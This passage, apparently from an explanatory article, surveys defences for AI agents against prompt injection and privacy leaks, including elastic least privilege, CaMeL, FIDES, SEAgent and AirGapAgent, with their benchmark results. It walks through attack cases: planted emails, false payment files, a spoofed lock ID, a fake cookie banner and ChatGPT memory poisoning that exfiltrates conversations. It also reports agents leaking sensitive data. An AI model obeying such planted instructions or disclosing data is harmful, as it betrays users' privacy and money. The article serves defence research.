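A defence that blocks everything scores 0 for leakage, the unnecessary access a defence leaves open, but it is useless. The researchers therefore also measured how many of the necessary calls each defence allowed. They tested five defences, including Progent and Claude Code's auto mode, and leakage varied widely. Two had almost the same leakage, but the agent's task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with one than with the other. Leakage also changed when a different model made the decisions, and when the researchers asked the same questions again. Progent's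 1.0% attack rate therefore doesn't show how much unnecessary access remained.

### Elastic least privilege

The systems described so far either allow an action or block it. In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed also charging the agent for the access it holds, an idea they call elastic least privilege. The agent would see the price of each option and could give access back early to save money. The software that issues credentials would enforce the limits even if the agent ignored the prices.

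The proposal has five parts:

- The baseline is the small amount of access that the agent always has, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most access it can obtain unless its owner changes the policy.
- A lease grants extra access for a limited time. In the authors' example, a lease lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- The budget pays for leases and refills steadily. If it runs out, the agent loses all its leased access.
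- The ceiling is a set of combinations that the agent may never have, whatever its budget. One of them is the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

The cost per minute depends on everything the agent has on lease:

cost per minute = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …), where *s* = 1 ÷ (1 − *φ*)

Each lease has a weight *w*, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier *s* depends on *φ*, the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already has. Under the Rule of Two, one property gives a multiplier of 1.5 and two give 3. A third would make the multiplier infinite, so the software refuses to grant it.

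A session keeps its properties after a lease ends, because the model's context may still contain what the agent has read.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated coding agent. Its budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. Someone asks it to repair a failing build in a public project. The agent first leases permission to read the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it finds the fault and also leases permission to write, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute. After another six minutes it finishes and gives up both leases, having used 93 units. It would have used 240 if it had leased both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes.

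The authors chose these settings to show how the model behaves, and no real agent took part. Most of the saving comes from returning the leases early. If the agent had leased both permissions at the start but returned them after the same 12 minutes, it would have used about 144 units. It is uncertain whether real agents would be this sparing. In the later test with labelled tools, which had no budget, showing the cost alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools.

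The same simulation includes an attack in which the agent, while summarising a public project's issues, encounters a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private project a minute. With access to eight, it uses 49.3 units of its budget a minute, up from 3.5, and the budget doesn't allow a ninth. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. The ceiling prevents the leak by blocking the agent's attempts to publish. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can read and for how long, and an agent that could publish might leak the code in seconds.

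### Elastic least privilege and the cancelled flight

The same settings give a different result for the traveller's assistant. Suppose the assistant has to lease access to the mailbox. The mailbox contains private messages and text from strangers, so opening it gives the session two of the three properties and a multiplier of 3. Reading has a weight of 1, so it uses 3 units a minute. The budget refills at 5 units a minute, so reading never exhausts it. The table leaves out the small extra usage added for repeated requests.

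| Request | Properties of the session | Cost per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Strangers' text and private data | 1 × 3 = 3 units | Allowed, and the budget stays full |
| Read the calendar as well | The same two | 2 × 3 = 6 units | Allowed; a full budget would last ten hours |
| Change the booking, pay, or write to the colleague | All three | No price | Refused |

The assistant could keep the mailbox open all day by renewing the lease every hour. The surcharge would be less than 10%, and the lease would still use the budget more slowly than it refills. The budget therefore barely limits how much mail the assistant reads. It had more effect in the coding example because the user's private code was in 48 separate projects, each of which needed its own lease. A mailbox that the mail service treats as a single resource needs only one lease, whether the assistant reads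 the airline's notice or ten years of correspondence.

The ceiling, by contrast, stops the errand as soon as the assistant tries to act. It would prevent the assistant from forwarding private messages to the stranger, but also from changing the booking, paying the fare difference and writing to the colleague. Giving up access to the mailbox wouldn't lift the block, because the session keeps its properties.

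Parkinson and colleagues expect some legitimate work to need more access than the ceiling allows, such as moving private code into a public project. They suggest that the owner approve a one-time exception, or that a trusted program clean the material and pass it to a separate session. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent has to read the same mail again. These cases may be unusual for a coding agent, but for a personal assistant they include nearly every errand that begins with an email and ends with a reply, a booking or a payment.

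The traveller would therefore have to approve the booking, the payment and the message, much as the Rule of Two requires. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building approval requests from facts the software holds, such as the task and the access requested, rather than from the agent's own explanation, which an attacker may control. This would make each request easier to judge, but someone who uses the assistant for many errands would still see a lot of requests.

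Some of these requests would be unnecessary. A note telling the colleague that the traveller will land at six needn't contain anything from the private messages. The ceiling blocks the note anyway, because the software records what kinds of data the session has read but not which data went into it.

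## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

If the software also recorded which data went into the note to the colleague, it could let the note through and still stop the private messages from leaving. Information-flow control does this by letting a program open the mailbox, labeling the data it reads, and checking the labels before any of that data goes anywhere. Access control decides only whether the program may open the mailbox.

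### Labels for writers and readers

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. One lists the people who could have written it, and the other lists the people who may read it. When an assistant combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the software works out the labels of the result:

possible writers of the result = writers of *x* ∪ writers of *y*

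permitted readers of the result = readers of *x* ∩ readers of *y*

If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one message and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both. The list of writers often reduces to a label of trusted or untrusted.

Before each action, the software can check two rules:

- The assistant may do something consequential, such as make a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice of action or its details.
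- The assistant may send data only to people who are already permitted to read it.

Under these rules, an assistant could read the traveller's whole inbox and still be unable to send it to the stranger. If the stranger's email led the assistant to try to forward the private messages, the software would block it, because an untrusted email influenced the choice and because the stranger isn't a permitted reader. A filter that checks only the destination, like the one that let files leak out of Cowork, couldn't distinguish this from an ordinary request to the mail service.

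The rule about readers can also block the note to the colleague, because the landing time comes from the airline's message, which only the traveller and the airline may read. Costa and colleagues also consider enforcing only the rule about untrusted influence. Data can then reach new readers, but only when nothing untrusted affected the decision to send it, so the software can assume the user intended to share it. A looser version checks the decision and the recipient for untrusted influence but not the text, so the note could include a time taken from an email.

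These checks work badly with an ordinary agent because there is no reliable way to determine which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the checks have to treat every part as an influence. Once the model has read one stranger's email, every later action counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. With the checks on, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 37.5% of the banking tasks, down from 98.8%, and 20% of the chat tasks, down from 93.3%.

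### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL keeps strangers' text away from the model that chooses the actions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

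1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model doesn't see the email.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
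4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the recipient against the user's policy. It can send to a known address without asking, and ask the user about an unknown one.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, nothing happens, because the quarantined model can't delete anything and the program has no step that does. The email could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had no defence against this, so CaMeL tracks the address's origin and checks it before sending.

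For the cancelled flight, the planning model would write a program that finds the cancellation notice, extracts the booking number, looks for a new flight and writes to the colleague. The stranger's email might corrupt one of the extracted details, but it couldn't add a step that forwards private messages. However, the planning model has to plan every step without reading the airline's notice, which might include a voucher or require the traveller to phone.

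The separation could also improve privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the traveller's own computer could read the mail. The company that runs the planning model would then receive the request but not the mail.

### How Microsoft's FIDES differs

In FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, the planning model works one step at a time and receives some of the results. The software hides a result only if showing it would make the conversation's label stricter. For example, the model might receive an email's date but only a placeholder for its text. It can pass the placeholder to another tool, or use a quarantined model to answer a question about the text.

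FIDES can also limit how much information the planning model receives in an answer. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting invitation and add it to the calendar if there is one. The quarantined model answers yes or no. A policy may accept this answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because a single yes or no can't contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model. A stranger could still get a false meeting into the calendar, but could not make the assistant forward the private messages.

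### Results on AgentDojo

In the 2025 tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks on FIDES with its checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none was a real breach. FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the category. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, it completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%.

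In these tests, the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. Labeling is harder for the developers of a real assistant, who have to do it before they know where an attack will come from.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code, ran it on the whole benchmark, and found that it completed a smaller share. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59.

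In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two newer models. CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks with its policy checks on and 67–71% with them off. Their own agent, Randori, completed 65–75% with its checks on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Randori can do more because its plan can "endorse" a particular piece of untrusted data, treating it as trusted for a stated purpose. Without endorsement, its completion rate fell to 54–63% on the two models tested.

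Both papers compare CaMeL with a system of their own, and 16 tasks is a small sample. But Garby and colleagues also cite a drop in another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 chat tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

Garby and colleagues also found that in about two-thirds of the task and attack pairs in the banking tests, the attack needs a step that the plan would never contain. For instance, if the user asks for a summary of recent payments, the plan has no step that sends money. Separating planning from reading generally stops these attacks before any labels are checked, so the labels may contribute less to a near-perfect security score than it seems.

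AgentDojo's tasks may also be too predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on tasks that change as the agent works. The defended agents built on GPT-4o completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent did.

### Labelling tools or checking the whole plan

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a framework that uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces fixed rules that the agent can't change. SEAgent labels whole tools instead of individual pieces of data. It builds a graph of which tools have fed information to the agent, and blocks a call if the path leading to it matches a forbidden pattern. One rule forbids moderately or highly sensitive changes after the agent has used a tool that returns unfiltered outside content.

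None of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against SEAgent, while 39.14% succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where SEAgent did about as well as the unprotected agent and raised two false alarms. Both false alarms occurred when the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

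These false alarms involve the kind of actions a personal assistant takes all day. If the tool that reads mail counts as a source of unfiltered outside content, the same rule would stop the assistant from changing the flight after reading the airline's notice. The user could set the rule to require approval instead, but that would bring back frequent approval requests. Labelling tools takes less work than labelling data, but it can't distinguish the airline's email from the stranger's.

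*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks by the apps an assistant uses. In one example, two apps calculate taxi fares, and the description of one contains an instruction for the planning model to leave out the other. ACE therefore writes its plan before looking at the installed apps. It then matches each step to suitable apps, considering each app separately, and checks where data would go before running anything. It would reject a plan that loads bank details and sends them through an email app cleared only for personal data.

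ACE has been tested on InjecAgent, a different set of attacks, so its scores can't be compared directly with those from AgentDojo. None of the 1,054 attacks succeeded, and ACE chose the right apps and ran them without errors in 75.2% of cases. ACE relies on the user to label every source of information, and it won't detect a leak from a source whose label is wrong.

| System | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
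|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES (2025) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | None, after inspection | 41–59%, by category |
| CaMeL, rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026) | AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| CaMeL, rerun by Garby and colleagues (2026) | AgentDojo, banking only | None in completed runs | 37.5% |
| Randori (2026) | AgentDojo, banking only | 2 of 1,296 | 65–75% |
| SEAgent (2026) | AgentDojo | None | Not reported |
| ACE (2025) | InjecAgent | 0 of 1,054 | 75.2%, by a different measure |

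### Doing whatever an email asks

For some requests, untrusted text determines what the assistant should do. If the user says "do what Alice's email asks", the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email. But if it reads the email, anyone who can alter or imitate Alice's message can choose the steps.

Garby and colleagues encountered this problem in a task that asks the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file. Both successful attacks on Randori replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but could not pay the real bill either. Labels show that the instructions came from the file, and the user wanted the agent to follow the file.

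In another task, the user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tools ran. With the policy checks off, an attacker could use this program to bypass the separation between planning and reading.

How often this matters depends on the task. Costa and colleagues judged that 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks need a plan that depends on the data, compared with about 43% of the banking and chat tasks. The office tasks involve mail and calendars, so the low figure is encouraging for personal assistants. But the benchmark's designers wrote these requests, and people may be less specific when they ask for help with their own inbox.

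Users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent summarising one issue in a software project finds that the issue depends on a second one and summarises both. The traveller would also expect the assistant to follow the airline's rebooking instructions. Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on who gave it and how far it departs from the user's request, and a label of "trusted" or "untrusted" captures only part of this.

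### An address that appears only in untrusted text

Suppose the colleague isn't in the traveller's contacts, and the assistant finds their address in a calendar invitation. Anyone who can send the traveller an invitation could have written that address. CaMeL can mark the address as untrusted, but it can't determine whether the address is correct.

Ji and colleagues show how this can fail. A homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker adds a line with a different ID to the message. CaMeL produced a correct plan but passed the attacker's ID to the lock. Ji and colleagues don't say whether CaMeL's policies were on. A policy that requires a trusted ID would have blocked both the attack and the homeowner's genuine request.

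CaMeL can ask the user in such cases, but the user may have delegated the search because they didn't know the address, so seeing it on an approval screen wouldn't tell them whose it is.

Better labels can help. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate the sender's address on many emails. The assistant could then accept an address given in a message that the colleague demonstrably sent, and distrust one in somebody else's text. If the colleague has never written to the traveller, the traveller will have to check the address some other way.

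### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL's policies, like Progent's, depend on tools with clear meanings, which an agent that clicks on a screen lacks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts CaMeL to screens without its data policies, keeping only the separation between planning and reading.

The planning model never sees the screen, so it has to write a plan with branches for whatever might appear there. A second model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the software follows the matching branch. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in AgentDojo.

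Without these restrictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the benchmark's automatically graded tasks. The restricted agent completed 57% of those 109 when it had five attempts at each, but only 28% on the first attempt. Five attempts may be acceptable for changing a font size, but an assistant that is paying for a flight should get it right the first time.

An attacker can also steer the agent down a branch that the plan already contains. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and using a second model to confirm what the first one detected, but attackers could still get past both checks.

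ceLLMate's checks on browser requests restore some of the missing meaning, but many desktop programs have no equivalent place to check.

### Information that leaks without being copied

Data can also leak through an agent's choices. If an assistant sends a message only when the traveller's bank balance is high, the recipient learns about the balance even if the message doesn't mention it. FIDES isn't designed to prevent this. Costa and colleagues say that preventing it would rule out nearly every visible action after the agent had read something private.

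CaMeL does track such choices, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. In a simplified version of their example, a program starts by assuming that the customer is rich and changes that answer if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that makes the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't record that the answer depends on the balance, and the program can reveal the answer. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks labels, and someone who could trigger enough retries might extract a secret one bit at a time.

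Randori's interpreter comes with a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no gaps of this kind. The proof assumes that developers have labelled the sources correctly, and an endorsement can still let bad data through. For the traveller, gaps in the tracking are a smaller danger than a false address, because an attacker would have to get unusual code into a plan written from the traveller's own request.

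### Telling the right person too much

An assistant can also disclose private information to someone it is supposed to contact. Suppose the traveller chooses a later flight because of a hospital appointment. The assistant tells the colleague the new landing time and, to be helpful, explains the reason. There is no attacker, and the traveller asked for the message. Enforcing the rule about readers would block both facts, since the colleague wasn't a permitted reader of either, and dropping the rule would allow both.

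The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Similarly, a colleague meeting a flight needs the landing time but not the medical reason.

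Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024) applied this theory in *AirGapAgent*. One model selects the facts the task requires from the user's data. A second model communicates with the outside party and receives only those facts. In their tests, an ordinary agent using Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but a single manipulative message from the outside party reduced this to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97% against the same message, because the second model didn't have the other facts to disclose.

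The ordinary agent's 94% means that it disclosed some data improperly even without manipulation. In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested agents for such leaks on everyday tasks such as writing a message. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, although both were told to protect privacy. Newer models do better on single tasks, but their errors add up. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models a user's stored profile and a series of tasks. The share of personal details that GPT-5 had disclosed improperly rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40.

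AirGapAgent applies least privilege to data, but its first model may select too much or too little, just as software that predicts permissions may grant the wrong ones. It is also harder to use with a mailbox than with a profile of facts, because a mailbox contains text from strangers, and an instruction planted there could influence the selection. Combining AirGapAgent with labels would help. Labels could stop the stranger from receiving anything, while a model selected what the colleague needs to know, though it would still sometimes make mistakes.

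### Memory that outlasts the session

When an assistant saves a planted instruction in its memory, it can lose the record of where the instruction came from. Suppose the stranger's email says that the traveller's new travel agent wants a copy of every itinerary, and the assistant saves this as a note. Weeks later, in a new session, the assistant treats the note as a fact about the traveller. The email is not part of that session, so software that tracks only the current session finds nothing untrusted.

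Anthropic expects planted memories to become a bigger problem as agents keep more information between sessions, and thinks checking saved material at the start of a session will need to become more common. Christodorescu and colleagues' case studies include SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory. Johann Rehberger, a co-author, showed in 2024 that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac app send the user's later conversations to an attacker.

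Labels therefore have to stay with the data when the assistant saves it. The note about the travel agent should still count as untrusted when the assistant reads it weeks later, and a note about the hospital appointment should keep its list of permitted readers. Elastic least privilege doesn't provide this. Parkinson and colleagues assume that the agent's memory is discarded when the session ends, and they say their session labels only approximate information-flow control.

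Ji and colleagues designed SEAgent's memory to avoid two mistakes. If the software keeps the conversation but loses the record of where its contents came from, an instruction planted in a web page can take effect at the user's next request. If it keeps everything, a harmless web search can make an unrelated request for a photo look like an attack. SEAgent clears the conversation after each request but stores past requests and tool results with their origins. For the next request, a model selects the relevant entries, and the software restores the record of their origins.

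This memory made SEAgent somewhat less accurate on API-Bank. It got 68.3% of the tool calls right on average, compared with 73.0% for an unprotected agent that kept the whole conversation. The gap was much larger on tasks that needed two tools, where SEAgent got 50.0% right and the unprotected agent got 74.4%.

SEAgent retrieves separate entries instead of merging them into a summary, so each entry keeps its own labels. If an assistant summarised a year of the traveller's mail, every sender would count as a possible writer of the summary, and probably only the traveller would be allowed to read it. The assistant could then hardly use the summary when writing to anyone else. With separate entries, it can use the airline's booking number without being bound by the restrictions on the private messages.
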